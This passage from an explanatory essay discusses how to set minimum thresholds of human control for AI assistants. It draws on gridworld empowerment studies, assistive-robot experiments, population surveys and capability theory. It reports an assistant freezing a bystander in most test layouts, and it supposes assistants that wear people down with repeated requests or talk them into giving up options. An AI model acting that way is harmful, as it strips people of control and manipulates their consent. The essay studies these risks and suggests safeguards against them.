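| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave clearly different results only for assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it estimates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements.

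These percentages do not show how often an assistant would break a 90% threshold. Yang and colleagues count any drop, however small, while a 90% threshold allows losses of less than a tenth. Random estimation error could also produce small drops, so an assistant with no real effect on the bystander might still appear to cause a drop in about half of the layouts. The 96% is therefore much stronger evidence of harm than the rates near 50%.

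Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment may also miss some losses. It measures how much the bystander's next action reveals about the bystander's position three steps later, assuming that everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random in the meantime. If the assistant is standing by a gap and would always block the bystander, the estimate still treats it as equally likely to move away.

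A different reference could reverse some of the verdicts. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant could move the box but learns to leave it there. Yang and colleagues count this as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. Measured against the level without the assistant, there would be no loss, because an idle assistant would also leave the box in place. There would also be no loss measured against the starting level, the latest level or the best level so far, because the bystander was trapped from the start.

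Comparing a trained assistant with a random one can also make the trained assistant look better than it is. A random assistant may push boxes into the bystander's way, and if it can freeze people, it will presumably do so now and then. This lowers the reference level, so a trained assistant could reduce the bystander's control somewhat and still match it. An idle assistant wouldn't push boxes or freeze anyone, so using it as the reference would reveal the loss.

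Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The researchers weighted the two people equally and noted that there is no agreed way to choose the weights. A threshold for the bystander would remove the need to choose weights, but if the designer based it on the bystander's starting level, the assistant could still leave the bystander trapped in the corner.

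## Thresholds the person sets

A designer can set a threshold at 90% of someone's current level without asking what that person wants. The person could instead choose the minimum. For example, someone who never goes to the cellar but hangs washing on the roof terrace every week could say so, and the assistant would then treat the cellar and terrace locks differently.

Few people can say how many bits of control they need, so the designer has to ask in ordinary terms and translate the answer.

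### Three ways of asking

The person could set the amount of help with a dial. Suppose the household dial controls how much the assistant may close on its own judgement, and the person turns it to 25%. If the designer treats this as a share of the 16 places, the assistant may keep four shut and 12 must stay open. If the designer treats it as a share of the bits, the person keeps 3 of their 4 bits, so only eight places must stay open. The dial looks the same either way, so the person should see how many places must stay open before confirming the setting.

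The person could instead list what must stay possible, such as getting to the street, the garden, the kitchen, the bathroom, the bedroom and the roof terrace. Recording only the number six would lose most of this information, because there are 8,008 ways to pick six places out of 16. The designer should keep the list alongside a minimum count. A list written in January may leave out the garden, so it helps to go through each season with the person.

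The designer can also ask about concrete situations and infer the number. Suppose the person ranks the 16 places by how much they would miss each one. The designer then describes life with only the top 8 open and asks whether it would be acceptable. The person says no to 8, yes to 12, no to 10 and yes to 11, so the threshold is 11. These four answers narrow 16 possible thresholds to one. But if the person gives a mistaken answer 10% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time, so the designer should repeat the questions that were close.

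The table applies each answer to the proposal to lock the cellar, the laundry room and the roof terrace.

| What the person does | Resulting threshold | Is the proposal allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the dial to 25%, read as places | 12 places | yes, 13 remain |
| Sets the dial to 25%, read as bits | 8 places | yes |
| Lists six essentials, including the terrace | those six | no |
| Answers four questions | 11 places | yes, if only the number counts |
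| Answers four questions, with the ranking kept | the 11 top-ranked places | only if all three rank in the bottom five |

The last two rows come from the same answers. The person judged 11 particular places acceptable, so a threshold that lets the assistant pick a different 11 does not match those answers.

The questions used to set a threshold should not mention a reward. Someone might give up the laundry room for £50 a month but not for £5, which shows their price for it. A threshold should hold however large the saving, so the designer needs to know what the person would refuse to give up for any amount on offer.

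### What a dial really changes

Researchers have tested a dial with a robot arm. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to pick up objects with an arm that they steered by joystick. The arm's direction was a mixture of two commands:

direction = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The person steered alone at α = 0, and the robot steered alone at α = 1. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so even at α = 1 the person decided when it moved and how fast.

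If the two commands count as equally strong, the person can no longer back the arm away from the robot's target once α reaches 0.5. When the person pushes directly away from the target, the movement towards it is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. At α = 0.4 this is −0.2, so the arm backs away. At α = 0.6 it is +0.2, so the arm keeps approaching a target the person is trying to avoid. The person can steer in any direction below 0.5 if they push hard enough to one side, but above it they can only reach positions nearer the target. A count of reachable positions would therefore hardly change as α rose from 0 to 0.49, and would then fall sharply. Collier and colleagues gave the robot the correct target, so their participants had little need to retreat, but a person whose robot has guessed the wrong cup would need to.

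Participants also had trouble noticing small changes. When two settings differed by 0.1, most people said the settings were the same. At a difference of 0.2, more people answered correctly than not. A dial marked in single percentage points would therefore have finer steps than its users can notice.

### What people choose

In the second part of the experiment, participants could turn the dial themselves whenever they liked. In 53.6% of the 192 trials the average setting was at or near 0.5, in 20.3% it was around 1, and in 4.7% it was 0. The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in two thirds of the trials participants didn't move it after the trial began. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have biased the result and suspect that using the dial took too much attention. A designer who offers a dial may therefore choose the threshold for about half of its users.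 Starting the dial at random positions would show how strongly the starting position affects the setting.

Participants who moved away from the middle went towards full help more than four times as often as towards none. Yet in the earlier tests, their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, had fallen as the robot's share rose. Paths were also shorter with more help, so participants had to trade off feeling in control against doing the task well. Most of them were under 31 and recruited from a general pool, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the findings directly to disabled people.

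In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 participants, four of them with spinal cord injuries, first tried a robotic arm with no help and with three preset amounts of help. They then asked for "more", "less", "a little more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average and never more than 15. An operator turned these requests into changes in three settings, including the largest share of the command the robot could take. If that share is 40%, the person always supplies at least 60%, so this setting comes close to a threshold. But participants couldn't adjust it separately, because each request changed several settings together.

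Each person customised the help twice, once for each of two tasks, making 34 rounds. In seven rounds, people were slower with their chosen setting than with the maximum preset, by at least one standard error. Gopinath and colleagues take this as a sign that people cared about more than speed. The time data are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only three trials per setting. If the two settings were equally fast, chance would produce a gap of that size in roughly one round in five, or about seven out of 34.

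The second round of customisation is better evidence. Uninjured participants reduced the help even though their performance got worse, while participants with spinal cord injuries increased it. Both changes were statistically significant, although the group with injuries was only four men. If the difference is real, a single default would be wrong for at least one of the two groups.

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) compared a version of a feeding robot that asked the user about each step with versions that automated one step. Ten people with mobility impairments tried the robot, and eight more watched videos of it online. Neither group clearly preferred more automation. The online group leaned towards the least automated version when errors seemed likely, but the differences were not significant. The groups were too small to establish that users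 are indifferent.

The feeding robot also shows why a percentage can fail to reflect what people care about. In the version that prompted users at each step, they chose between two ways of spearing the food and two ways of bringing it to the mouth. That gives four combinations, or 2 bits, per bite, and automating the spearing leaves 1 bit. A 90% threshold on these choices would forbid the change, although some users might happily let the robot decide how to spear a strawberry and might feel differently about when the fork approaches their face.

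Preferences also depend on the occasion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured voice control when eating alone, but rated a web page more highly when they had company. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) reports that, outside the laboratory, being able to vary the robot's autonomy helped users recover when something went wrong. One participant used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. A threshold set during a quiet demonstration may therefore be wrong for a noisy canteen.

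People differ in how much assistance they prefer. In *SARI* (2022), nine of ten participants favoured a robot that learned to recognise and repeat their tasks, even though no assistance scored best for returning control to them. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, although manual control took more effort.

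*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a much larger survey, asked US workers about their jobs. It introduced the Human Agency Scale, whose five levels run from full automation through equal partnership to work that a person must drive. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, according to *From Tool to Agent* (2026). Workers generally wanted more human involvement than experts considered necessary. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 occupations, so making it the default would not match what workers most often wanted in the other 57.

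These levels are not thresholds. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), which reused the scale, asked workers how much of their collaboration would be needed to complete a task effectively. A worker can answer "very little" and still want to keep the task. The levels are also ordered but not evenly spaced by definition, so the third of five does not mean 60%.

### The cut-off in Empower

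Language-model assistants already have a setting that resembles a threshold, although developers choose it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a method called Empower, in which the assistant is meant to complete predictable text and hand back control when the person has a real decision to make.

The developers take finished programs and cut each one off at some point. A language model then estimates how likely the rest of the text is, and the assistant learns to supply the longest continuation that satisfies

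−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

The cut-off η (eta) is in bits. If η is 3, the continuation must have a probability above one in eight. Suppose the next six words of a message are each 95% predictable and are followed by a destination that could equally be any of 16 places. The six words total 0.44 bits, and the destination adds 4. If η is 3, the training example ends before the destination and the person fills it in. If η is 5, the example includes the destination, so the assistant learns to choose for them.

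In the user study, programmers accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, and most preferred Empower. They were comparing two finished assistants, so their preference is weak evidence of which η they would have chosen.

Empower applies η while preparing the training data, so changing it after training would have no effect. To let users set it, the developers could train several versions with different values of η, or check each suggestion against η as the person writes and cut it short where necessary. They would also have to explain the setting, and showing the same email completed with three different cut-offs would be clearer than asking for a number of bits.

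Some people's writing is harder for the language model to predict, so with the same η the assistant would also stop sooner for them than for someone with a conventional style. If people accept many suggestions and their writing becomes more like the model's, a fixed η could allow longer and longer completions.

Letting the user set η would still not guarantee them a minimum of control overall, because η limits each suggestion separately. If the user accepts ten suggestions of 2.9 bits each, the assistant has made 29 bits of the choices. The rule also treats predictable text as unimportant, but "I agree to the terms" may be both highly predictable and binding. For cases like this, the user would need a second control, such as a list of things the assistant must never fill in, which might include payments, recipients and consent.

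### When the stated minimum adapts

The main objection to letting people set their own threshold is that they may get used to having less. Suppose that whenever the designer asks, the person says they need four places plus half the number currently open. With 16 open, they ask for 12. If the assistant then closes four, leaving 12, they ask for ten, and once only ten are open, they ask for nine. The decline stops at nine, because they then ask for 8.5, which still means keeping nine.

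In general, if the stated minimum is a + b × level, and the assistant always closes every option it's allowed to, the level slides towards a / (1 − b), which is eight in this example. Only a, the part of the answer that doesn't depend on current circumstances, keeps the level from sliding towards zero. If a is zero and b is 0.9, the level slides just as it does under a rule that sets the minimum at 90% of the latest level. A designer can estimate a and b by asking the same people for their minimum at different levels. A person can sound certain about their minimum even when b isn't zero.

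Evidence from AI assistants shows that approval can be a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The severe form of each appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some people asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and seemed to send them unchanged.

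Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. Approval was also above average when the conversation contained signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that was not their own. The method partly explains these lower ratings, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret.

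The finding is a good reason not to infer a minimum threshold from ratings, because an assistant that lowered the threshold whenever the person seemed pleased could lower it for people it was misleading. The finding is also a reason to ask people again once they have seen the consequences.

But the study doesn't establish that stated minimums adapt. It examines conversations one at a time, so it can't track how a person's standards change. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The study defines disempowerment in terms of distorted beliefs and inauthentic choices, while a threshold concerns the options a person has. Deception and loss of options can each occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer, which they do not regard as harmful in itself.

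The case for accepting the person's answer anyway is strong. Two people with the same 16 places can need quite different ones, and each knows things about their own life that no designer can measure. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that replaces a person's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even if it is meant to help. A designer who overrides a person's stated minimum runs the same risk. It is also not clear that people ask for too little, since the workers in the US survey wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary. The workers' answers don't settle the question, though, because people may ask for less after working with AI for some years.

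A person may also set a lower minimum because they have learned from experience that they don't miss the cellar. To tell this apart from resignation, the designer can have the assistant open everything for two weeks and then ask again. If the person still says they don't need the cellar, their answer deserves more trust than one they gave while it was locked.

### Rules for lowering the threshold

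A person who wants more protection should get it at once. Requests to reduce it are harder to handle, and a designer can slow those down in three main ways.

| Safeguard | Impulsive request | Slow adaptation | Pressure from the assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week's wait, then confirmation | good protection | little | good, if the assistant stays silent | delays changes the person really wants |
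| Yearly review after two weeks with everything open | none until the review | good protection | some, if a human runs it | disruption and staff time |
| A second person's consent | good protection | depends on whether they remember how life was before | good, if they are independent | gives someone else a veto |

A waiting period is especially useful against repeated requests. Suppose the assistant asks every week whether it may lock the terrace, and each time there is a 5% chance that the person is too tired to refuse. Over a year, the chance that they agree at least once is 93%. If the change takes effect only when they agree again a week later, and the two answers are independent, the chance that it takes effect within the year is about 12%. The answers won't be independent if the person is depressed for a month. Forbidding the assistant to raise the subject would be simpler and safer,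 and the person could still bring it up.

A yearly review guards against adaptation only if it doesn't start from the person's present situation. Asking "You have nine places now, is that enough?" encourages them to say yes. The reviewer should instead show them their original list and ask what has changed.

Requiring a second person's consent carries the most risk. A carer who has to supervise time in the garden benefits from keeping it locked, and a relative may worry more about falls than about boredom. The person should choose who gives consent, and whoever they choose should be able to block a reduction but not propose one. This veto limits the person's own authority, so it makes sense to confine it to the essentials on their list. A week's wait is enough for the cellar, which isn't essential.

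### Choosing to have fewer options

People often narrow their options deliberately, as the family in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does by having a child. People shouldn't have to wait a week for the assistant's permission to do this.

The simplest arrangement is a waiver that covers only the specific loss. When the lodger rents the laundry room and the roof terrace, for example, the person is left with 14 places against a minimum of 15. If the designer lowers the minimum to 14, the assistant will be allowed to lock two other rooms once the lodger leaves and the count returns to 16. A waiver that names the two rented places and ends with the tenancy prevents this. The minimum stays at 15, and the rule counts those two places as available until the tenancy ends.

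A decision like having a child has no end date and is irreversible, so the waiver has to be permanent. It should still cover only the options that the decision removes. If new parents can't travel far, for example, the waiver doesn't also allow the assistant to lock the garden.

The designer also has to consider who suggested the change. If the person decides on their own to rent out a room, the assistant can record the waiver. If the assistant suggested it, the change should go through the same safeguards as any other reduction. Otherwise an assistant optimizing for lower heating costs could talk the person into giving up one room after another, each time with a valid waiver.

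A harder case is a person who asks the assistant to restrain them later. Someone who wanders at night might ask it to keep the front door shut after midnight, then demand at two in the morning that it open the door. The lock works only if the assistant refuses the second request. One compromise is to open the door after a delay that the person chose in advance, such as 30 minutes. The street then counts as unreachable within the household's 15-minute horizon, so the delay needs its own waiver. The person can still reach the street within the hour, and the assistant must open the door immediately if there is a fire.

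### People who cannot state a threshold

The designer should check whether the method of asking is the problem before deciding that someone can't state a threshold. Gopinath and colleagues accepted spoken requests for more or less help, and offered a joystick mode that required no twisting because many users lack the hand function to twist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues let people operate the web page with a single switch that needed very little movement. Someone who can't use a dial or answer questions about 11 places may still be able to point to a picture of the garden.

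If a person once stated a threshold but no longer can, that earlier statement is the natural starting point. It may be out of date, so people who know the person should check it against what he or she does now. If a person with dementia repeatedly tries the garden door, that is a reason to put the garden on the list, even if they left it off five years ago. But if someone stops trying a door, that isn't in itself a reason to take the garden off the list, because they may have given up after always finding the door locked.

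Restrictions set during a crisis should be temporary. Sharma and colleagues say that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. In the household, a doctor might authorise the assistant to keep the roof terrace locked for three days. The terrace should then unlock automatically unless someone renews the lock, so that the person regains control if nobody acts.

Some people have never been able to state a threshold, and their reactions may be too hard to interpret. A relative can speak for them, but often has only ever seen them live a restricted life. The designer then needs evidence about how much control other people in similar circumstances have.

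## Thresholds taken from population norms

If someone has never had access to more than one room, a threshold set at 90% of their current control leaves them in that room, and they may not know what else to ask for. The designer can instead use a population norm, such as the 10th percentile of control in a comparison group, which nine in ten people reach or exceed, or 60% of the group's median. A norm differs from a standard, which is based on an argument about what everyone should be able to do, such as getting outdoors, whether or not most people can do it now.

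### A norm and a standard for the same household

Suppose the person in the household is 80 and uses a wheelchair, and a survey has counted how many places people can reach within 15 minutes. The table applies each norm, with invented figures, to the proposal that would leave the person with 13 of their 16 places.

| Comparison group | Median | 60% of the median | 10th percentile | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
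| Everyone | 30 | 18 | 14 | fails both |
| People over 75 | 20 | 12 | 8 | passes both |
| Wheelchair users | 10 | 6 | 3 | passes both |

Whoever picks the comparison group largely decides the threshold. The person's 16 places are already below 60% of the median for everyone before the assistant locks any. If the comparison is with other wheelchair users, the same rule would let the assistant lock ten places, and a threshold at the 10th percentile would let it lock 13.

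A threshold set as a share of the median also depends on the unit. If the median is 30 fully reliable places, or 4.91 bits, then 60 per cent of it is 18 places when calculated in places. When calculated in bits it is 2.94 bits, which requires the person to keep only eight places. The 10th percentile does not have this problem, because converting places to bits leaves everyone in the same order. It is 14 places, or 3.81 bits, and either figure allows the same changes. A percentile also needs no true zero, which removes one of the difficulties with percentages of attainable utility.

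The drawback of setting a threshold at a low percentile is that it depends on the people with the least control. If local care homes start locking their gardens, the 10th percentile may fall while the median stays the same.

A standard for this household might require the person to be able to get to the bathroom on 99% of attempts and to the street on 95%. The proposal meets this standard because it affects neither. A lift that responds to half of the person's calls fails if they need it to reach the street and have time for four calls, because they would get out on only 94% of attempts. That result doesn't depend on how well other people's lifts work. But someone has to justify the percentages chosen. For a person who goes out once a day, 95% means being stuck indoors about 18 days a year, and 90% means twice as many.

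### What surveys of control measure

A norm in bits would require measuring empowerment in a large sample of people, which nobody seems to have done. Published values are for mazes, simulated people and language-model agents. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and empirical testing of their measure to a companion paper.

Researchers in social care measure control by asking people about it. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, a questionnaire for people who use care services, has a question on how much control they have over their daily life. England's yearly survey of adults who receive long-term support through their council includes this question, and *Measures from ASCOF, England* gives the answers for 2024 to 2025.

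| Control over daily life | Share of people | Share at this level or lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Some, but not enough | 17.7% | 22.7% |
| Adequate | 42.9% | 65.6% |
| As much as I want | 34.4% | 100% |

The 10th percentile falls on "some, but not enough", so a threshold set there would let an assistant reduce people's control to a level that respondents call insufficient. The 25th percentile falls on "adequate" for England as a whole and for the North East, where 20.3% of people have less than adequate control. In London 28.0% do, so the 25th percentile falls below "adequate". An assistant that used each region's 25th percentile as its threshold would therefore protect adequate control in the North East but not in London.

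A standard that everyone should have at least adequate control is the same in both regions. About 146,000 of the 643,050 people eligible for the survey would currently fall short of it.

These figures describe people who already need care. According to the *Personal social services ASCS report, England*, 59% of them are 65 or older, and more than a quarter live in residential or nursing care. Only 24% of the people who received the questionnaire returned it. The statisticians weight the answers to match the eligible population, but if people with little control are less likely to reply, the true share of people without enough control is higher than reported.

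A designer also can't assume that the people around a care user have plenty of control. In the 2023 to 2024 survey of unpaid carers, 15.1% reported an unmet need for control over their daily life and another 63.3% reported a partially met one. The carers' questionnaire offers three answers instead of four, so the two distributions can't be merged into a single norm.

The answers also depend on what people want. Someone who can reach three places and wants no more may report as much control as someone who can reach 40. If people have adapted to having less, a norm built from their answers reflects that adaptation.

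### The case for a common minimum

The capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, can be used to argue for a standard directly. It judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. People disagree about what makes a good life, but almost any life requires the ability to form a plan, act on it and change it. If certain basic abilities are necessary for that, everyone has a claim to a minimum of each. Nussbaum lists ten such abilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment.

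London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this claim into a condition on AI systems. Let b be a way of living that is open to the person, r(b) its scores on the basic capabilities, and θ the minimum for each score. The person's real freedom is

Q* = every available b for which r(b) ≥ θ on each capability

If Q* contains at least one way of living before the system acts, it must still contain at least one afterwards. A high score on one capability can't make up for a score below the minimum on another.

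The condition is stricter than checking each capability separately, because a single way of living has to meet all the minimums at once. Suppose a wheelchair's battery allows one outing a week, and the person needs one outing to see a friend and another for physiotherapy. They could meet the minimum for affiliation or for bodily health, but not both, so Q* is empty even though each minimum would pass a separate check.

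London and Heidari's minimum applies to what a person is free to do, so someone who could go out but prefers to stay in all week is not below it. An assistant has no reason to urge them to go out.

London and Heidari hold that everyone has a right to a non-empty Q*, but their condition covers only people who start with one. For anyone else, they set the weaker duty of not reducing the person's access to basic capabilities any further. An assistant could satisfy that duty and still leave someone confined to one room. A designer who wants the assistant to help that person leave the room has to treat the minimum as a target to reach as well as a limit on losses.

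The argument doesn't determine what belongs on the list or how high each minimum should be. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that Nussbaum favours one list for every context, while Sen thinks people should draw up lists for particular contexts. Sen also recommends settling such questions through public discussion, which researchers in England have tried.

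### How a public workshop chose "good enough"

They used ICECAP-A, a questionnaire on what adults are able to do and have. It covers five areas: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four levels, from 1 (for example, being unable to feel settled and secure in any area of life) to 4 (being able to in all areas). This makes 4⁵, or 1,024, possible states. A scoring system based on the UK public's judgements gives each state a value from 0, for no capability, to 1, for full capability.

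There is some evidence that the questionnaire captures freedom. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* surveyed 418 people in the UK and found that their questionnaire scores tracked how free they felt slightly more closely than measures of health or happiness did. The scores did not differ with how deprived people's local area was.

The scores also depend on the values of whoever judged the states. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* studied parents in China but used the British values because no Chinese ones existed. British opinions about how much independence matters compared with friendship therefore affected the Chinese parents' scores.

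In *Using deliberative methods to establish a sufficient state of capability well-being*, Kinghorn (2019) asked members of the public to choose the minimum. He invited people chosen at random from electoral registers in the West Midlands, and 62 attended one of eight one-day workshops in 2016. They first discussed four fictional people, including a 19-year-old with depression and a 68-year-old with dementia, and filled in the questionnaire for them.

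Kinghorn then explained that people below the "good enough" level would have priority for public support, and that people at or above it would be offered none. For each area, participants started at the worst level and asked themselves whether they would be happy for society to leave someone there without help. They shaded every level where the answer was no. After comparing and debating their answers, they repeated the exercise and voted on a group result.

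Nine participants later met at a final workshop to choose among the groups' results. They voted in rounds, dropping the least popular options, until two remained. Level 3 in all five areas won six votes to three. At that level a person can, for example, feel settled and secure in many areas of life and be independent in many things.

Level 3 throughout was also the most common choice when Kinghorn pooled the individual answers. Other researchers had earlier used the same state as a convenient illustration, without consulting the public. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although level 3 is an obvious compromise on a four-level form. The sample is weak because only 1.6% of the people invited attended, older women were over-represented, and nobody from three of the eight workshops came to the final one.

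The larger problem for a designer is that the participants were deciding when the public should pay for help, not when an assistant may restrict someone. Their reasons included limited budgets, doubts that services could provide love or enjoyment, and worries about discouraging self-reliance. These are weaker reasons for letting an assistant lock a garden door that the person can already use. Someone who thinks public support should stop at level 3 has not agreed that an assistant may take people from level 4 down to level 3.

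One participant also feared that a government could use the result to justify raising everyone only to a "scrape by level". A manufacturer could use it the same way.

### Falling short in one area or in several

Under Kinghorn's threshold, a person falls short if they are below level 3 in any area. Only 32 of the 1,024 states pass, because each of the five areas must be at level 3 or 4. If a person had to be below level 3 in every area to fall short, only 32 states would fail. Kinghorn describes an intermediate approach from poverty research, in which people fall short if they are below the minimum in at least a chosen number of areas. If that number is two, 832 states fail and 192 pass.

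The strict rule is the natural one for an assistant because the alternatives would let the assistant remove someone's independence entirely as long as the other four areas stayed at level 3. But under the strict rule, many people will start below the threshold for reasons an assistant can't change, such as grief or debt.

The University of Bristol's *Use of ICECAP in decision making* distinguishes years of full capability, which count every gain, from years of sufficient capability, which count only changes below the threshold. Under the sufficiency measure, a loss from level 4 to level 3 would not count. That may be reasonable for a council deciding whom to help, but an assistant guided only by this measure would treat the loss as harmless.

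### From questionnaire answers to a rule

Before the assistant locks a door, it has to predict whether doing so will put the person below the threshold, but a questionnaire can only measure this afterwards. To turn questionnaire scores into a rule, a designer would need data linking people's answers to things the assistant can measure, such as how many places they can reach and how reliably and quickly they can get there.

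Suppose a survey found that 70% of people who can reach 12 places report at least adequate control, as do 85% of people who can reach 16. If the share rises at a roughly constant rate between those points, it reaches 80% at about 14.7 places. A designer who wanted a share of at least 80% would set the threshold at 15, and the proposal to leave 13 places would not meet it.

The survey alone can't show that opening doors causes people to feel in control, because healthier people may reach more places and feel more in control for other reasons. The designer would have to change what people can reach, ask them again, and compare their answers with those of people whose access stayed the same. Different groups may need different conversions, because a person with memory problems might feel more in control with eight familiar places than with 16. Each conversion would also need a safety margin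 for estimation error.

Much of ICECAP-A still could not be predicted. Data from door sensors might help to predict independence, but it contains little information about love or achievement. Workshop participants complained that one question covers love, friendship and support together, and that people could interpret the phrase "many things" differently. The *initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)* describes other questionnaires that follow Nussbaum's list and include control over one's environment. These questionnaires may be closer to what an assistant affects, but they would also need converting.

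An assistant might instead fill in the questionnaire on the person's behalf. People who have tried this have given very different answers. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* (Kinghorn and Afentou, 2020) analysed the scores that 61 workshop participants gave to the same fictional person with dementia. The scores averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the threshold were 0.5, the person could pass or fail depending on who filled in the form.

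Kinghorn and Afentou also cite a Dutch study in which care staff and relatives often disagreed about the same nursing home residents. The researchers suggested that staff compare a resident with other residents, while relatives compare the resident with their own past. If so, an assistant trained on staff ratings would apply the home's norm even though no one chose it. If every resident's garden door is locked, staff may not rate the locked door as a loss.

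London and Heidari do not currently intend their model for automatic compliance checks, and they expect that use to raise ethical and technical difficulties. Heitzig and Potham add that a list of basic capabilities is hard to compile, and that an assistant would need a deep understanding of what situations mean to people to apply it. Their own measure treats all possible goals alike, so it can't single out the few that everyone should be able to attain.

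### When the minimum is out of reach

Some disabled people may be unable to meet a common minimum, however much help they have. One workshop participant doubted that the fictional person with dementia could reach level 2 or 3 for achievement. An assistant given an impossible target might take pointless or intrusive steps to get closer to it.

London and Heidari respond by letting the minimum depend on the person's own characteristics, so that it can be lower for someone with a profound disability, but not on the person's resources or the society they live in. A norm based on people with the same impairment, by contrast, also reflects how badly other people have designed buildings and services.

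Suppose the median for wheelchair users is ten places only because of stairs, and would be 22 if every building had ramps and lifts. Sixty per cent of the present median is six places, while 60% of the higher one is 13.2, which rounds up to 14. The proposal to leave 13 places meets the first threshold but not the second. The second comes closer to London and Heidari's view, but someone would have to estimate the median of 22, because no survey of people's present lives contains it.

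Lowering a person's minimum because of a disability therefore requires evidence that no available help would let them reach the original level. Low expectations of the person are not enough evidence, since expectations are often lowest for the people who depend most on an assistant.

### Large losses above the minimum

Someone who can reach 40 places could lose 22 of them before reaching a norm of 18. Some theories of justice accept this. According to Kinghorn, such theories claim that it is especially important to bring people above a threshold, and that inequalities above it do not matter. A designer can accept the first claim without concluding that losses above the threshold are harmless.

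London and Heidari allow a system to shrink a person's real freedom if the person stays above every minimum and gets some benefit in return. But they add a second condition, which protects the life plans that the person has considered and values. A keen gardener who loses their greenhouse may still meet every minimum while losing what they had organised their life around.

This condition requires information about the individual, which a population norm doesn't contain. The designer would have to take that information from the person's stated list or limit losses to a fraction of the person's own reference level.

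### When everyone loses control together

A threshold based on a population norm can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the disease and governments' responses restricted whole populations, which is why *Braving the waves* used ICECAP-A to study well-being in seven European countries. If a lockdown halves the median number of places people can go from 30 to 15, a threshold set at 60% of the median falls from 18 to nine. An assistant could then lock more doors and still meet the threshold, when people already have fewer places to go.

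Assistants could also cause the decline themselves. Suppose everyone has one, each assistant reduces its user's control to the threshold, and the designers update the norm every year. Under the 60% rule, the median falls from 30 places to 18, then to 11, seven, five, three and finally two. If the threshold is instead set at the 10th percentile, everyone who had more than 14 places drops to 14, but the 10th percentile stays at 14, so the decline stops after one round. By then nobody has more than 14 places, which is about the most that anyone in the worst-off tenth had at the start.

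The designer can prevent this by using the norm from a year before assistants were common, although that norm won't rise when new transport or technology gives most people more control. A standard avoids the decline because it doesn't depend on what other people have, but it can also become too low as expectations rise.

### Taking the higher of two lines

The World Bank faces a similar choice between fixed and relative minimums when it measures poverty. Its societal poverty line is the higher of a fixed line, which is the same in every country, and a relative line, which rises with the country's median income or consumption. When the Bank introduced it in 2018, the fixed line was $1.90 a day and the relative line was $1 plus half the median, adjusted for differences in prices. The Bank has since updated these amounts. Under the 2018 amounts, a country with a median of $1.50 had a relative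 line of $1.75, so the fixed line applied. In a country with a median of $10, the relative line of $6 applied.

For the household, the fixed line might be ten places and the relative line three places plus half the median. With a median of 30, the threshold is 18. If assistants reduce everyone to that threshold, it falls to 12. If they do so again, it falls to ten, where the fixed line stops it. If people generally gain control, the threshold rises.

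The Bank uses its poverty line to count poor people, and nobody lowers incomes because they are above it. An assistant, however, may reduce people's control and options to its threshold to save money. The fixed part of that threshold should therefore be high enough for people to live well, not just to avoid needing urgent help.

Even then, the two thresholds don't protect someone with 40 places from a large loss. Adding a third threshold, set at 90% of the person's own level at installation, and applying the highest of the three protects that person too.

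| Places at installation | 90% of own level | Threshold when the median is 30 | Threshold when the median is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 16 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 10 |

The person with one place now has a threshold well above their present level, which gives the assistant a reason to help. It can make more places available without taking the person to them. Several workshop participants similarly thought that public services should offer support without forcing it on anyone.

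Taking the highest figure also makes it more likely that the assistant can't meet the threshold. If the person with one place could reach at most 12 with every available form of help, a requirement of 18 is useless as an instruction. The designer could instead require the assistant to help the person reach those 12 places, forbid it to cause any further loss, and record the six missing places as a shortfall for a council or landlord to address.

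## Worst-case guarantees

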